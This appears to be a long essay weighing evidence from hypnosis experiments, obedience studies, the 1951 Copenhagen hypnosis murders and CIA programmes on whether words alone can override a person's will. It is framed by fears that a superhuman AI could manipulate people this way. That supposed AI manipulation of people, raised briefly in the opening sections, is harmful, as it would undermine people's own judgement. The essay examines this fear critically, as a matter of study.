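# Hypnosis, suggestibility and subliminal messages as evidence on whether human minds can be hacked

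## What it would mean to override a person's will

Hypnosis is a procedure in which a hypnotist asks a person to relax and concentrate, then tells them that certain things will happen, such as an arm growing heavy or a name slipping from memory. Many people respond, and they often report that the effect happened by itself. Subliminal messages are words or pictures shown too briefly or too faintly for anyone to notice. The public has long believed that both techniques can make people act against their will, and psychologists have spent decades testing this. These results have recently become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because some writers on AI fear that a machine much cleverer than any human could find words, sounds or images with the power that hypnotists and advertisers claimed but did not have.

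The testable version of the fear is that a clever enough persuader could find an input that makes most people act against their will. An input here is anything a person sees or hears, excluding money, injections and guns.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, denies even a small version of this. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023, he told the host, Rob Wiblin, that no intelligence in the universe could put together ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. Wiblin, who worries much more about AI than Caplan does, agreed. He had just said that only so much manipulation is possible, though we don't know exactly where the limits are. Caplan's claim covers only ten words, one man and an act that most people resist very strongly, and he gives no argument for it beyond his confidence about how words work. But earlier in the conversation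 he said that a psychologically normal person who follows a very biased news source for long enough will find it hard not to pick up the bias, and he was willing to call the result a kind of brainwashing.

The opposing claim, that humans are "hackable", rests on an analogy with computer security, where an attacker who knows of an unnoticed flaw in a program can sometimes gain full control of the machine by sending it the right string of characters. People who apply this analogy to brains start from the premise that for any act a person is physically able to perform, some brain state would produce it. The premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't show that anyone could work out which state that is, or bring it about with speech or images. A state that a surgeon could produce with electrodes may be impossible to produce with speech. Sceptics add that the human counterpart of a software exploit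 looks more like junk food, which gets people to eat somewhat more than they otherwise would but doesn't change the rest of their behaviour.

### Persuasion, deception, threats and bribes

Every day people do things they don't want to do, so "against their will" needs a more precise definition. A bank clerk might hand a stranger the contents of her till for several reasons. If the stranger pointed a gun at her, he used a threat, which changed the consequences of refusing but left her judgement intact. A bribe would have changed the consequences of agreeing. If he wore the uniform of the firm that collects the cash, he deceived her, and she would have refused had she known what she was doing. If he talked to her for an hour about the wickedness of banks until she believed the money ought to be his, he persuaded her. Persuasion changes what a person wants or thinks is right, through reasons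 or appeals to feeling.

To override a person's will is to get them to do something they would refuse on reflection, by an input alone, without threats, payment, drugs or a false belief that the act is harmless. For example, a clerk hands money to a man because of something she heard or saw. She knows who he is, has nothing to gain or fear from him, and would say, if she stopped to consider, that she ought to refuse.

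The boundary with persuasion is the least clear. A cult recruit who gives away his savings after two years of sermons, and approves of having done so, counts as persuaded under this definition. This may seem just as sinister. But people who fear words that work like a password are worried about something faster that doesn't depend on what the target thinks. Evidence about sermons doesn't settle whether such words exist.

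Much of the public argument uses the word "superpersuasion" instead, and people mean different things by it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, applies it to four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems did better than expert humans at changing views on policy and the amounts people might give to charity. This is ordinary persuasion done well. Other writers include blackmail, bribery, deception, drugs and hypnosis. By that definition, an AI could become a superpersuader by digging up secrets, and probably few people would call that impossible. Sceptics who take the word to mean talk alone and opponents who include blackmail are therefore arguing about different claims. Others take it to mean the power to persuade anyone of anything, which is the easiest version to attack. Override allows fewer means than the definition that includes blackmail,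 but it requires a much larger effect than Clark describes, because someone whose view on a policy question moves a few points after a conversation has not acted against their will.

### What happens in a hypnosis session

A session opens with the hypnotic induction, usually instructions to relax and concentrate, which marks what follows as hypnosis. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* (Lush and Dienes, 2019) reports that researchers long argued over whether the induction also puts people into a special state of consciousness, the "trance" of popular accounts, and that many have since given the question up as one that present theories cannot usefully settle. The paper also reports that a person's response to suggestions without an induction is the best predictor of their response after one.

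The hypnotist then gives suggestions, which are statements that something will happen or be felt. A person who responds to one has the sense that it happens by itself. Someone told "lower your arm" lowers it deliberately, whereas someone who responds to "your arm is getting heavy, so heavy that it is sinking" feels the arm go down. This is a movement suggestion, the simplest type. In a challenge suggestion, the hypnotist says that the arm has become as stiff as an iron bar and then invites the person to try to bend it. Those who respond strain at it and fail. Suggestions can also produce hallucinations. Orne (1962), in *Antisocial Behavior and Hypnosis*, a long review of whether hypnotists can make people commit crimes, gives the example of a subject who believes he is swimming and feels the water, tastes the salt and hears the ocean. To produce amnesia, the hypnotist says that the person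 will remember nothing of the session until a certain signal. Afterwards the person cannot recall the session, although Orne notes that the forgotten events still influence what the person does.

A posthypnotic suggestion takes effect after the session, often on a cue. Orne watched a hypnotist, a counsellor at a boys' camp, tell one of the kitchen staff to interrupt the camp director's Sunday service the next day and loudly tell him that his moustache looked atrocious and would have to go. The man did it with great confidence.

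Hypnosis is a fair place to look for override of the will because people who undergo it commonly describe a compulsion or say that they could not resist. Lush and Dienes treat this experience of involuntariness as the central feature of all hypnotic responding. People rarely say this about advertisements or speeches. Hypnosis also consists almost entirely of words, usually spoken to a willing subject in a quiet room. If words can take over a person's conduct, hypnosis should be one of the likelier places to see it.

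People's testimony that they felt controlled doesn't prove that they were. Orne points out that a person may feel completely controlled and still be able to end the session when the hypnotist asks for something disagreeable, while another may feel free even though outside events determine everything he does. According to cold control theory, which Lush and Dienes test, a hypnotic response is an intentional act that the person experiences as involuntary. On this view, a man who "cannot" bend his arm is holding it stiff himself without being aware that he intends to. According to a rival theory, dissociated control, the brain's executive control over action really does weaken, but Lush and Dienes judge that a large body of evidence goes against it.

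Some experimenters asked subjects to resist. In the late 1920s P. C. Young had people choose one item from his list of suggestions before he hypnotised them and try not to carry it out, and they succeeded despite a deep trance. W. R. Wells repeated the experiment in 1940 and found the opposite. J. G. Watkins later described a subject who could not resist even when offered a cash reward. Orne attributes the disagreement mostly to demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment from which participants infer what the experimenter expects of them. He gives more weight to refusals that no experimenter had asked for. One patient who showed every sign of deep hypnosis would not make a fist, but did so without hesitation once she was awake. She had often been punished for fist fighting as a child. Another woman had privately decided beforehand not to be taken back to her childhood, and she woke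 up of her own accord when the hypnotist began to try it. These are anecdotes, but the refusals surprised the hypnotist, so his expectations are a poor explanation for them.

### Four conditions for a case of override

The dispute went back at least to the 1880s, when physicians of the Nancy school in France held that a hypnotised person is an automaton who complies with any suggestion. Their rivals at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris had seen even deeply hypnotised people refuse what they found disagreeable. Orne noticed that each side could explain away any contrary result. Believers in the hypnotist's power said that a subject who refused to commit a crime had not been hypnotised deeply enough, and their opponents said that a subject who complied must have had criminal tendencies all along.

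The way out is to fix beforehand what would count. A case shows override of the will only if it meets four conditions:

1. The person would refuse the act on reflection.
2. The person believes that the act is real and harmful.
3. People who get identical treatment, but without the technique, refuse.
4. The technique works on most people, not on a few.

Three of these requirements come more or less directly from Orne's analysis of hypnosis, and they apply equally well to a subliminal tape or a chatbot. The requirement that the technique work on most people comes from the claim being tested.

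The kitchen worker at the boys' camp shows why it matters whether a person would refuse on reflection. Orne remarks that telling off a pompous director must have been extremely gratifying, and hypnosis gave the man an excuse. A shared belief that the subject cannot resist may generally provide such an excuse, since a person who thinks himself powerless doesn't feel responsible. Orne compares this to the way armies get their members to do destructive things without much guilt. He also thought it possible that hypnosis, like alcohol, sometimes leads people to do things they are in two minds about, such as cheating in an exam or stealing from someone they detest. If it does, the hypnotist has gained some real influence, though over someone who was already partly inclined to act.

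It is hard to establish what the person believes about the act. An experimenter might tell a volunteer that a capsule contains deadly poison and then order him to swallow it. If the experimenter clearly means the order, the volunteer has to conclude that the capsule isn't poison or that an antidote is at hand, because no responsible investigator would kill his subjects. A more serious command therefore makes the danger less believable. This problem applies to the best-known experiments in the field, in which hypnotised people reached for apparently venomous snakes and threw acid at a person.

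Hypnosis might also make a person misperceive what he is doing. For example, a hypnotist might give a man a gun, tell him it is a cigarette lighter, and have him light a cigarette with the barrel pointing at his head. Orne would count this as a success for hypnosis if hypnosis, rather than an ordinary trick, caused the false perception. This would be a terrible power, but it would still be deception by unusual means, because the man would remain unwilling to shoot himself.

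The comparison with people who get the same treatment without the technique matters because almost everyone underestimates what people will do when simply asked. Orne used to begin lectures by asking one student to take off his jacket, another to swap neckties with his neighbour, and someone else to remove his shoes. Nobody ever refused, and he would then point out that if a hypnotised subject had done the same, the audience would have marvelled at the hypnotist's control. When he asked casual acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they usually answered "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in an experiment answered "Where?" The manner of asking must also be the same, because people are more likely to refuse when casually asked whether they would be willing to pick up a snake than when firmly told to do it. He therefore recommended comparing hypnotised subjects with simulators,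 who do not respond to hypnosis but are instructed to fake it before a hypnotist who does not know who is faking.

The restriction to most people matters because people vary in how they respond to hypnosis, and a striking result with a highly responsive subject may tell us little about anyone else. A technique that controlled one person in fifty would still be dangerous if its user could find that person. But the danger would be different from that of a technique that worked on most people, and Caplan could well be right about himself even if it existed.

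Orne sketched an experiment that would come close to meeting every requirement except the one about most people. A graduate student who is running a study of hypnosis invites a subject to his home one evening and hypnotises him with a signal they have practised. He tells the subject to steal a copy of an examination from the department chairman's office and then forget having done it. The student himself must pass this examination for his doctorate. That motive is essential because the subject might otherwise see the request as part of an experiment and assume there were safeguards. Some of the subjects are simulators. If they refuse, or report the student to the senior investigator, while some of the hypnotised subjects steal the paper, then hypnosis has made people do something they would not otherwise have done. If both groups steal it about equally often, the result is inconclusive. Orne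 thought a rigorous test unlikely, mainly because of the ethical limits that experimenters set themselves.

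## The snake and acid experiments

The first experiments on whether hypnosis could make people commit crimes used props. In the 1880s, French hypnotists handed their subjects a rubber dagger and told them to stab someone, or gave them a sugar pill and called it poison. Around 1940, experimenters usually tested theft, leaving a dollar bill or someone's wallet on a table and telling the hypnotised subject to take it. Results varied between experimenters, and Orne didn't think they meant much either way, since a student whose professor tells him to take a dollar can assume that the professor will pay it back. A convincing test needed an act that looks dangerous even to someone who trusts the experimenter.

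L. W. Rowland, at the University of Tulsa, tried two such acts in 1939. He put a large, active diamondback rattlesnake in a box, suggested to two deeply hypnotised people that it was a coil of rope, and asked them to pick it up. One reached for it at once and hit a pane of invisible glass. The other came out of hypnosis and refused to continue. Two more hypnotised subjects tried to grasp the snake even without the suggestion that it was rope. Two subjects also threw concentrated sulphuric acid at an assistant's face, although Rowland had told them that it was very dangerous. For comparison, he asked 42 people of various ages and backgrounds to come to the laboratory and pick up the snake. All but one were badly frightened and would not go near the box.

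P. C. Young, who in the 1920s had found that hypnotised people could resist suggestions, published a similar experiment in 1952 with snakes and nitric acid. Seven of his eight deeply hypnotised subjects did what he told them. When he asked the same people in the waking state, they recoiled.

Rowland and Young both concluded that hypnosis had produced dangerous behaviour that nothing else would have produced. But the hypnotised and waking people differed in more than hypnosis, so the gap between seven out of eight hypnotised people complying and one out of 42 waking people is less decisive than it looks. Both men put strong pressure on their hypnotised subjects to comply. Neither put the same pressure on people who were awake, who could easily refuse to pick up a rattlesnake.

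### The replication in Sydney

In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) tried to separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of hypnosis. They worked at the University of Sydney in 1960, partly funded by the Human Ecology Fund, a CIA front. They followed an unpublished description of the apparatus and procedure that Young had given them.

Orne and Evans chose six students who could readily enter deep hypnosis, hallucinate during it and have complete amnesia afterwards. Six others, who had not responded to at least two long attempts to hypnotise them, served as simulators. Evans told each simulator to fool an experienced hypnotist by acting as if whatever the hypnotist said were really happening, and said that this was very difficult but possible. Each simulator had watched one good subject under hypnosis but got no coaching, and none of them knew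 that the session would involve dangerous acts. Orne, who did the hypnotising, did not know which of the twelve were pretending, so he could not press the hypnotised ones harder.

After the induction, the subject sat in front of a large wooden box with a window in it. Two hidden lamps inside the box gave the only light in the room. A sheet of plate glass could slide silently across the window, and it was so hard to see that several curious members of the psychology department bruised their knuckles on it. The hypnotist told the subject that he would have an irresistible urge to do whatever he was asked, then had him take out a coin, a piece of chalk, a gecko and a harmless green tree snake. Next, an assistant in thick X-ray gloves put in a red-bellied black snake, whose bite can kill if untreated. The hypnotist stressed the danger and told the subject to pick the snake up by the middle and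 put it in a bag. By then the glass covered the window, so anyone who reached for the snake hit the glass instead.

Next the hypnotist poured real fuming concentrated nitric acid into a shallow beaker, and the subject watched it dissolve a copper-alloy halfpenny for about a minute. He then had to take the coin out with his bare hand, as quickly as he could, and plunge hand and coin into a basin of soapy lukewarm water. While the hypnotist washed the subject's hand and stood between him and the box, the beaker was swapped for an identical one filled with a harmless liquid of the same colour. The partition across the middle of the box was removed, and Evans, who had recruited the subject, was sitting at the far end. The hypnotist told the subject that he was furious with Evans for getting him into this, and ordered him to throw the acid in Evans's face.

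Orne and Evans also tested several groups without hypnosis, to find out how much depended on the manner of asking.

| Group | How the experimenter asked | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Six hypnotised students | Firm orders; he expected them to comply | Five did everything. The sixth became so upset at the sight of the harmless lizard that the session stopped |
| Six simulators | Exactly the same, since he could not tell them apart | All six attempted everything |
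| Six waking students who knew they were a comparison group | Firm orders; he expected them to comply | Five attempted both acid tasks, but two of these five refused the snake |
| Six waking students | He asked whether they would be willing, and expected refusal | Three reached for the snake; only one attempted the acid tasks |
| Waking students who did no easy tasks first | Inconsistently, because the two experimenters had misunderstood each other | Two reached for the snake and threw the acid; a third went for the coin |
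| The five compliant hypnotised students, awake the next day | He asked whether they would be willing, and did not insist | Mostly refusals, though two tried the snake and the throwing, and another took out the coin |
| Faculty colleagues | Informally, in Rowland's manner | All refused, even the coin |

Young's and Rowland's observations were therefore sound. Hypnotised people will do these things, and most people will not do them when merely asked. But the simulators were just as willing as the hypnotised students. Simulators hesitated more over the snake and threw the acid more violently, some hurling the beaker as well, while hypnotised students sometimes failed to splash their target. The observer knew which students were hypnotised, so his reports of these small differences are weak evidence.

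A simulator may have an unusual reason to comply, because he is trying to please one experimenter by deceiving another. The waking students who got firm orders had no such reason, and they did almost as much. Orne and Evans concluded that the experimenter could virtually decide beforehand what a subject would do, by subtly signaling which response he expected. But half the students they expected to refuse reached for the snake, possibly because the experimenter pressed them harder than he had meant to.

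### What the students believed

Nearly everyone who complied said afterwards that they had felt quite safe. They had found the tasks repugnant, and some had strong emotional reactions, but they were sure that responsible scientists would not let an experiment harm them. They supposed that someone had milked the snake of its venom or removed its fangs. Some decided that the liquid was not acid, even as they put a hand into it. They thought that the man at the end of the box would duck or jump into a nearby tub of water, or that the glass was back in place. One student thought he was an illusion produced by mirrors.

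The Sydney students were often wrong about the details, since the snake was venomous and the first beaker did hold acid, but they were right that the experimenters had taken precautions. They judged the acts harmless, as did the students who were not hypnotised, so they did not override their own judgement when they obeyed.

The hypnotised students reported one difference when they compared the two days. Under hypnosis they had felt more passive and had not been much concerned about the consequences or what safeguards existed. This isn't the same as trusting the safeguards, and if hypnosis does reduce such concern, it could matter where no safeguards exist. But the reports come from five people who by then knew they had been hypnotised and may have been describing what they thought hypnosis does.

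The experiment allows no conclusion about whether hypnosis can produce antisocial acts, as Orne and Evans say explicitly. If all the simulators comply, hypnosis cannot raise the compliance rate any further. The groups were also tiny, and Orne and Evans declined to run statistical tests on them. They needed to show only that people without hypnosis would do the same things under the same treatment.

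They doubted that any laboratory experiment could do better. An experimenter can only request acts that he has made safe, and subjects know this. Orne's laboratory had looked for a request that people would refuse and had not found one. In one attempt, the experimenter gave subjects a stack of pages covered in random digits and told them to add up the rows, then tear each finished page into at least 32 pieces. The subjects kept going for longer than the experimenters were willing to wait.

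### Tests with room for refusal

Experimenters can also measure how much people will do, instead of whether they will do it. *Hypnosis, motivation and compliance* (Orne, 1966) describes several attempts. Orne's group gave people a large stack of postcards and asked them to mail one back every day. Those who responded strongly to hypnosis sent no more cards than those who did not respond to it. The strong responders also tended to arrive late for experiments. When a colleague asked people to choose the strongest electric shock they would tolerate, those unresponsive to hypnosis chose stronger shocks.

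These requests were mostly made outside hypnosis, so they show that responsive people are not especially obedient in general. P. London and M. Fuhrer tested the effect of hypnosis more directly. They told both highly responsive and unresponsive people that they were hypnotisable enough for the study, gave them all the same relaxing induction, and then tested them on a physical task. If anything, the unresponsive people did slightly better. Evans and Orne repeated the experiment in detail and found no difference. Orne adds that a posthypnotic suggestion tends to be less effective than a simple request, even though the person who carries it out feels compelled to.

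In the 1970s, Eugene Levitt and his colleagues instead tested acts that harm nobody but that some people find objectionable. They chose cutting an American flag in half and mutilating a Bible. In two experiments, 14% of the hypnotisable subjects and 16% of the simulators refused to cut the flag, while 33% and 20% refused to mutilate the Bible. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate report on the same two acts, a quarter of all subjects refused one or the other.

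These tasks suit the question better than the snake task because enough people refuse them for an effect of hypnosis to be visible. If hypnosis could overcome a scruple, fewer hypnotised people than unhypnotised people should have refused, but somewhat more of them refused the Bible task. Levitt's group concluded from the two experiments that hypnosis probably cannot be used generally to coerce behaviour. In the separate report, they drew no conclusion about its power and claimed only to have found a suitable kind of task.

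A smaller experiment first divided 24 students susceptible to hypnosis into 12 who morally objected to calling someone a "dirty son of a bitch" and 12 who did not. The experimenter then suggested that they say this to an intruder, who was an accomplice. Some were hypnotised when they heard the suggestion and others were awake. One of the 12 who objected said it, compared with six of the 12 who did not object. The students' moral views seem to have mattered more than whether they were hypnotised, though the groups were too small to rule out some effect of hypnosis.

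In 1973, William Coe and two colleagues tested whether hypnotised people would commit a far more serious act, dealing in heroin. In *Hypnosis and Will*, a blog post reviewing this line of research, Heap (2025) reports that people pretending to be hypnotised were as likely to obey as people who really were. Heap doesn't think these experiments were very good, perhaps partly because of the ethical difficulties. He also complains that some hypnotists still cite them as proof that hypnosis can override the will, usually without having read them.

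In all these tests, the subjects knew they were in an experiment. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania once tested people who didn't know they were being tested. They told 17 excellent hypnotic subjects that for the next 48 hours they would touch their foreheads whenever they heard the word "experiment". The real test took place in the waiting room, where the receptionist used the word as the subjects were leaving and again when they came back the next day. Five of the 17 responded consistently. So some suggestions do persist when the experimenter isn't watching, but here only in a minority of people chosen for their responsiveness, and the act was harmless.

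Bryant and Hung (2013), in *Oxytocin Enhances Social Persuasion during Hypnosis*, report a more recent experiment on unusual behaviour under hypnosis. They screened 850 students and selected 28 highly hypnotisable men. Before hypnosis, 15 of the men took a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, and 13 took a placebo. Neither the men nor the experimenter knew who had taken which. The hypnotist then suggested that the men would feel an urge to swear while describing their weekend, to sing out loud to background music, and, after the session, to get up and dance when they heard "Let's take a break".

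In the oxytocin group, 80% swore and 67% danced, compared with 39% and 23% of the placebo group. The groups did not differ in singing. With groups this small, the result could easily fail to replicate. It is also weak evidence on whether hypnosis compels anyone, because there was no comparison group without hypnosis and the study tested the effect of a spray rather than a message. The placebo figures are more informative. Most men in that group did not swear and most did not dance, even though they had been selected for responding to most hypnotic suggestions and risked nothing worse than embarrassment. Bryant and Hung say that a more rigorous study would need explicitly antisocial behaviour and a setting that participants do not perceive as an experiment.

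### Kline's cases

The psychologist Milton Kline believed he had evidence of this kind. His best case was an attorney who had volunteered for an experiment on the legal implications of hypnosis. Orne (1972) recounts in *Can a hypnotized subject be compelled to carry out otherwise unacceptable behavior?* that hypnotists got this man to expose himself in what appeared to be a public place. The police had helped keep the public away, presumably without the attorney's knowledge.

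This is much harder to dismiss than the snake experiment. An attorney who exposes himself in public risks his career, and the man did it repeatedly. However, it mattered who asked. One of the five hypnotists failed and left the study because he had strong feelings about it. Of the other four, only the one who already had a relationship with the man could get him to do it by direct suggestion. Nobody tested whether the man would have done it for the same person without hypnosis. The man also knew that he was in an experiment about hypnosis and the law, and he may well have assumed that the experimenters would protect him. Orne was struck by how calm the man was six months later, when he was allowed to remember what he had done.

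In 1972 Kline added three cases of hypnotists who had come to him for therapy. A physician said he had used hypnosis to seduce women, and a student said he had used it to seduce children. Another physician had told a patient under hypnosis not to eat between meals. When she disobeyed, he was furious and suggested that she would kill her pet dog if she kept ignoring his commands. She ate between meals again, killed the dog and had a psychotic episode.

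Orne replied that in each case something other than hypnosis was enough to explain what happened. Patients often develop intense feelings for a therapist, and therapists have exploited such feelings without hypnosis. The hypnotists' belief in their own power probably also affected their behavior. As for the dog, the patient had been provoking her doctor, he had shown her how angry he was, and she may have feared he would refuse to see her again. Orne thought she might have done the same with an equally reckless doctor who had never heard of hypnosis.

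This is plausible for the seductions, where ordinary abuse of a position of trust is a familiar explanation, but much less so for the dog. Orne had criticised others for explaining away every inconvenient result after the event, and his account of this patient's motives comes close to doing the same. But the story came from a disturbed man describing his own power to his therapist, and even in his telling, the suggestion not to eat between meals failed, though it was far easier to follow than one to kill a pet.

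The psychologist J. G. Watkins argued that a hypnotist could lead someone to commit a crime without force, by changing what the subject perceives until the crime seems acceptable. Orne answered that the changed perception is never complete, since a hypnotised person who "cannot see" a chair still walks around it. He also retold a story from Pierre Janet about a deeply hypnotised woman at the Salpêtrière hospital. In front of judges and magistrates, she willingly stabbed people with rubber daggers and poisoned them with powdered sugar. After the visitors left, the students suggested to her that she was alone and would undress, and she promptly woke up. Apparently she had known all along which acts were pretence.

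### Obedience without hypnosis

Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, which he began to publish in 1963, suggest why the Sydney simulators were so willing. A volunteer acted as "teacher" and was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the strength each time. The learner was an accomplice, and the shocks were not real. As the shocks seemed to grow stronger, he complained, screamed, begged for the experiment to stop and eventually seemed to pass out. Forty psychiatrists guessed that about one person in a thousand would continue to the end. According to Orne, between 30% and 66% did.

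Orne explains this the same way he explains the snake experiment, by arguing that the request itself implies that the act is safe. This explanation is easier to accept for a snake in a box than for a man screaming in the next room, and some of Milgram's volunteers may well have believed that they were hurting him. If so, an experimenter who merely told them to go on came closer to making people act against their conscience than any hypnotist in these experiments.

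The Sydney experimenter got five of six ordinary waking students to reach for a coin in fuming acid and then throw what looked like the same acid at a man's face, mostly by making it clear that he expected them to. The results can be read as reassuring evidence that hypnotists have no special power over the will, but they also show that the experimenter didn't need any. Orne acknowledges that an unscrupulous person could use the pretext of an experiment to get people to harm themselves or others. He accurately calls this trickery, since the people deceived would wrongly believe that the act was safe. Their will would not be overridden, but anyone they threw acid at would be injured all the same.

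This kind of influence depended heavily on the relationship between the experimenter and the person being asked. Orne and Evans showed the same snake and acid to the psychology faculty at Sydney, but could not persuade any of them to take even the coin out of the beaker. The faculty had not signed up as subjects, and they saw the two experimenters as colleagues making a strange request.

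## Crimes blamed on hypnosis and the CIA's attempts to use it

The students in Sydney reached for a venomous snake because they trusted the experimenters to keep everyone safe. A man who shoots a bank cashier has no such assurance, so real crimes lack the main weakness of the laboratory tests. But nobody can repeat a crime without the hypnotist to see whether the man would have committed it anyway.

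In the 1880s, physicians at Nancy and the Salpêtrière were arguing over whether a hypnotised person can refuse a suggestion, and lawyers took up the question too. Liégeois, a professor of law at Nancy, thought hypnotists could make people commit crimes. According to *The Medico-Legal Aspect of Hypnotism* (1887), a short note in the medical press, he wanted the courts to punish whoever made the suggestion and to spare the hypnotised person as an "irresponsible agent".

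In Paris, the government appointed a committee of magistrates and professors, which met weekly at the Salpêtrière. *Recent Studies of Hypnotism* (1887), a letter from Paris to a medical journal, describes two of its tests. Brouardel, the Paris professor of legal medicine, asked a hypnotised patient to accept a loan of fifty francs. She refused at first, but weakened as he pressed her and signed a legally valid receipt for money he never gave her. When she woke, she recognised her signature but could not remember why she had signed or whether she had received anything. Another doctor, Babinski, told a hypnotised patient to make a will in his favour. She objected that she was too young to die and wanted to leave her property to her family. After about ten minutes of persuasion she gave in, and at a later session she left him everything she had, about thirty francs and a few pieces of jewellery.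 She said she had acted of her own free will, but also that she had been obliged to do it, and she could not say why.

The letter concludes that such patients are not legally responsible for what they do. This conclusion is hasty, because both women were hospital patients and doctors pressed them until they yielded. Nobody tried ten minutes of the same pressure on a patient who was awake. However, the receipt shows how hypnosis could help a swindler even if it gives him no power over the will, because someone who cannot remember whether she got the money would struggle to dispute the debt.

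Brouardel doubted that suggestion could be used for crimes against the person. He thought a woman had to consent before anyone could hypnotise her. He had also noticed that hypnotised patients take in a great deal. Some who overheard rude remarks about themselves complained sharply when they woke.

The argument had not moved far by the time *Hypnotism and Crime* (1898), an editorial in the British journal *The Hospital*, reviewed it. Milne Bramwell, a doctor who used hypnosis, had questioned deeply hypnotised people, and they told him that they kept their sense of who and where they were. He also said that they resisted suggestions they disliked. The editorial objects that if suggestion can change beliefs, we should not put much trust in what hypnotised people say about their own freedom. It also quotes a Dr Mercier, who feared that a hypnotist could present a crime as an innocent act. Stage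 performers got people to eat a tallow candle by telling them it was celery, and he saw no reason why a butcher could not be made to cut a child's throat in the belief that it was a sheep's. This would be deception, as in Orne's example of the gun mistaken for a cigarette lighter.

### The Copenhagen murders

The best-known conviction for a crime committed through hypnosis came in Denmark. On 29 March 1951, Palle Hardrup cycled to a bank on Nørrebrogade in Copenhagen, fired into the ceiling, threw down a bag and told the staff to fill it with money. When the cashier hesitated, Hardrup shot and killed him, and then killed the manager. He rode to a nearby building, sat down in the stairwell and let the police arrest him.

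In *Hypnosemordene*, a podcast episode from the Danish National Museum, Lindblad discusses the case with Frederik Strand, who runs the Danish Police Museum. Strand says Hardrup's calm puzzled the officers from the start. Hardrup admitted the robbery at once and said a guardian spirit had made him do it. A psychiatrist, Max Schmidt, diagnosed him with paranoid schizophrenia.

The bicycle belonged to Bjørn Schouw Nielsen, who phoned the police himself to say so. He and Hardrup had shared a cell in Horsens State Prison, where both were serving sentences for helping the German occupiers during the Second World War. Nielsen was older and already knew something about hypnosis. At night the two practised yoga and hypnotised each other, and they came to believe in a guardian spirit they called X. After their release they met again and, with a well-known Danish Nazi, helped to found a political party,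 which needed money.

Early in 1952 Hardrup changed his story and said that the guardian spirit was really Nielsen. The authorities ordered a new psychiatric examination, which found that Hardrup was not schizophrenic but had been under Nielsen's influence, partly through hypnosis. About forty statements from prisoners and guards supported this, describing Nielsen handling Hardrup like a puppet. During the trial, policemen stood between the two men so that Nielsen could not catch Hardrup's eye. The court sentenced Nielsen to life imprisonment and Hardrup to indefinite detention.

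The psychiatrist Paul Reiter supplied the theory behind the verdict. He had studied hypnosis and crime for years and already believed that a hypnotist could make someone commit a crime. He told the court that people under hypnosis can do things they would not normally do, as long as they see the act as morally justified. According to Reiter, Nielsen had manipulated Hardrup's thoughts and feelings since their time in prison, repeating his suggestions until murder seemed acceptable and even inevitable.

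If Reiter was right, Hardrup's will was changed over several years, and by the day of the robbery he approved of what he was doing. That would be persuasion rather than override, as with the cult recruit. It is also very hard to say what hypnosis contributed. Hardrup had spent long periods locked up with an older man who taught him, shared his politics and told him about a spirit that both of them believed in. People in that position can become dependent without hypnosis. The prisoners and guards had no obvious reason to invent their stories, but they saw one man dominating another and could not tell how he did it.

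Nielsen admitted hypnotising Hardrup but denied doing it to cause a robbery, which he said his hypnosis could not do. He accepted some moral responsibility because he had told Hardrup that the party needed money. This account obviously served his own interests, but so did Hardrup's new story, which moved the blame for two murders onto someone else. Hardrup also claimed that Nielsen still controlled him through X-shaped marks on the walls of the police headquarters. Investigators did find something like crosses there, though Strand doesn't know who made them.

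Strand thinks Hardrup robbed the bank to fund the party. He describes Hardrup as a probably unstable man who had always looked for something to believe in, and who found it first in Nazism and then in the party. Strand finds it strange that people came to see Hardrup as an innocent. Hardrup had taken part in shoot-outs and had belonged to the HIPO, an auxiliary police force that was among the most hated groups in occupied Denmark, so it is far from clear that he would have refused, on reflection, to rob a bank at gunpoint.

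The investigators also ran hypnosis experiments on the two men, some before an audience. These confirmed that Hardrup could be hypnotised, which nobody disputed, but couldn't establish whether a suggestion would make him kill people many hours later. When the Danish Supreme Court upheld Nielsen's sentence, the official medical council said it could neither confirm nor reject Reiter's theory. In December 1956 the council went further and attributed Hardrup's disturbed state of mind to another person's influence, which had involved hypnosis.

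Nielsen then complained to the European Commission of Human Rights. According to the Committee of Ministers' *Nielsen against Denmark* (1961), the Danish courts had convicted him of instigating the killings "by various means including hypnosis", and of instigating another bank robbery, which Hardrup had carried out in 1950. The Commission considered whether Denmark had told Nielsen clearly enough what he was accused of, and whether he had received a fair hearing. It found no violation, and the Committee of Ministers agreed in October 1961. Neither body ruled on whether hypnosis can make someone commit murder. The phrase "various means" suggests that the Danish courts did not have to decide how much hypnosis had contributed.

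Both men left prison in 1967. Nielsen killed himself in 1974, and Hardrup died in 2012.

### When the hypnotist is also the doctor

Reiter's book about the case also describes German hypnotists who abused their patients. The hypnotists induced patients to hand over large sums of money, commit crimes, and attempt murder and suicide, although all of these attempts failed. These details come from *Against Their Will* (Lippard, 1992), a letter to the magazine *Fortean Times* that summarises the cases from a later book by Leo Katz.

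The failures don't show that the patients refused, because someone who tries and fails hasn't refused. But this is a third-hand summary, and the letter gets other details wrong, such as describing the live rattlesnake in Rowland's experiment as a fake. The payments are the easiest part to believe and to explain without giving hypnosis any special power. Patients trust the person who treats them, usually see him alone, and expect him to ask for things they don't understand. If they also remember the sessions badly, they may take a long time to realise that something is wrong.

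### What the CIA wanted from hypnosis

While Danish psychiatrists were examining Hardrup, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was trying to learn whether it could use hypnosis. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published many of the records. In April 1950 the agency's director approved $65,515 for a project called BLUEBIRD, which was to send teams of a psychiatrist, a hypnotist and a polygraph technician to question defectors and agents. The agency expanded the project under the name ARTICHOKE the following year. In 1953 it also authorised MKULTRA, a much larger research programme on controlling behaviour that became notorious for giving people LSD without their knowledge.

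Morse Allen, who led the early work, was fascinated by hypnosis. Marks, in *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate*, a history based largely on documents he obtained from the CIA, reports that in 1951 Allen took a four-day course with a stage hypnotist who boasted of using hypnosis to seduce women. Allen then asked secretaries to stay after work and hypnotised them. He got them to steal secret files and pass them to strangers, to steal from each other, and to start fires. An internal review, the CIA's *Project ARTICHOKE* (1975), estimates that the agency's security staff ran several hundred hypnosis experiments in its buildings, apparently on employees who volunteered.

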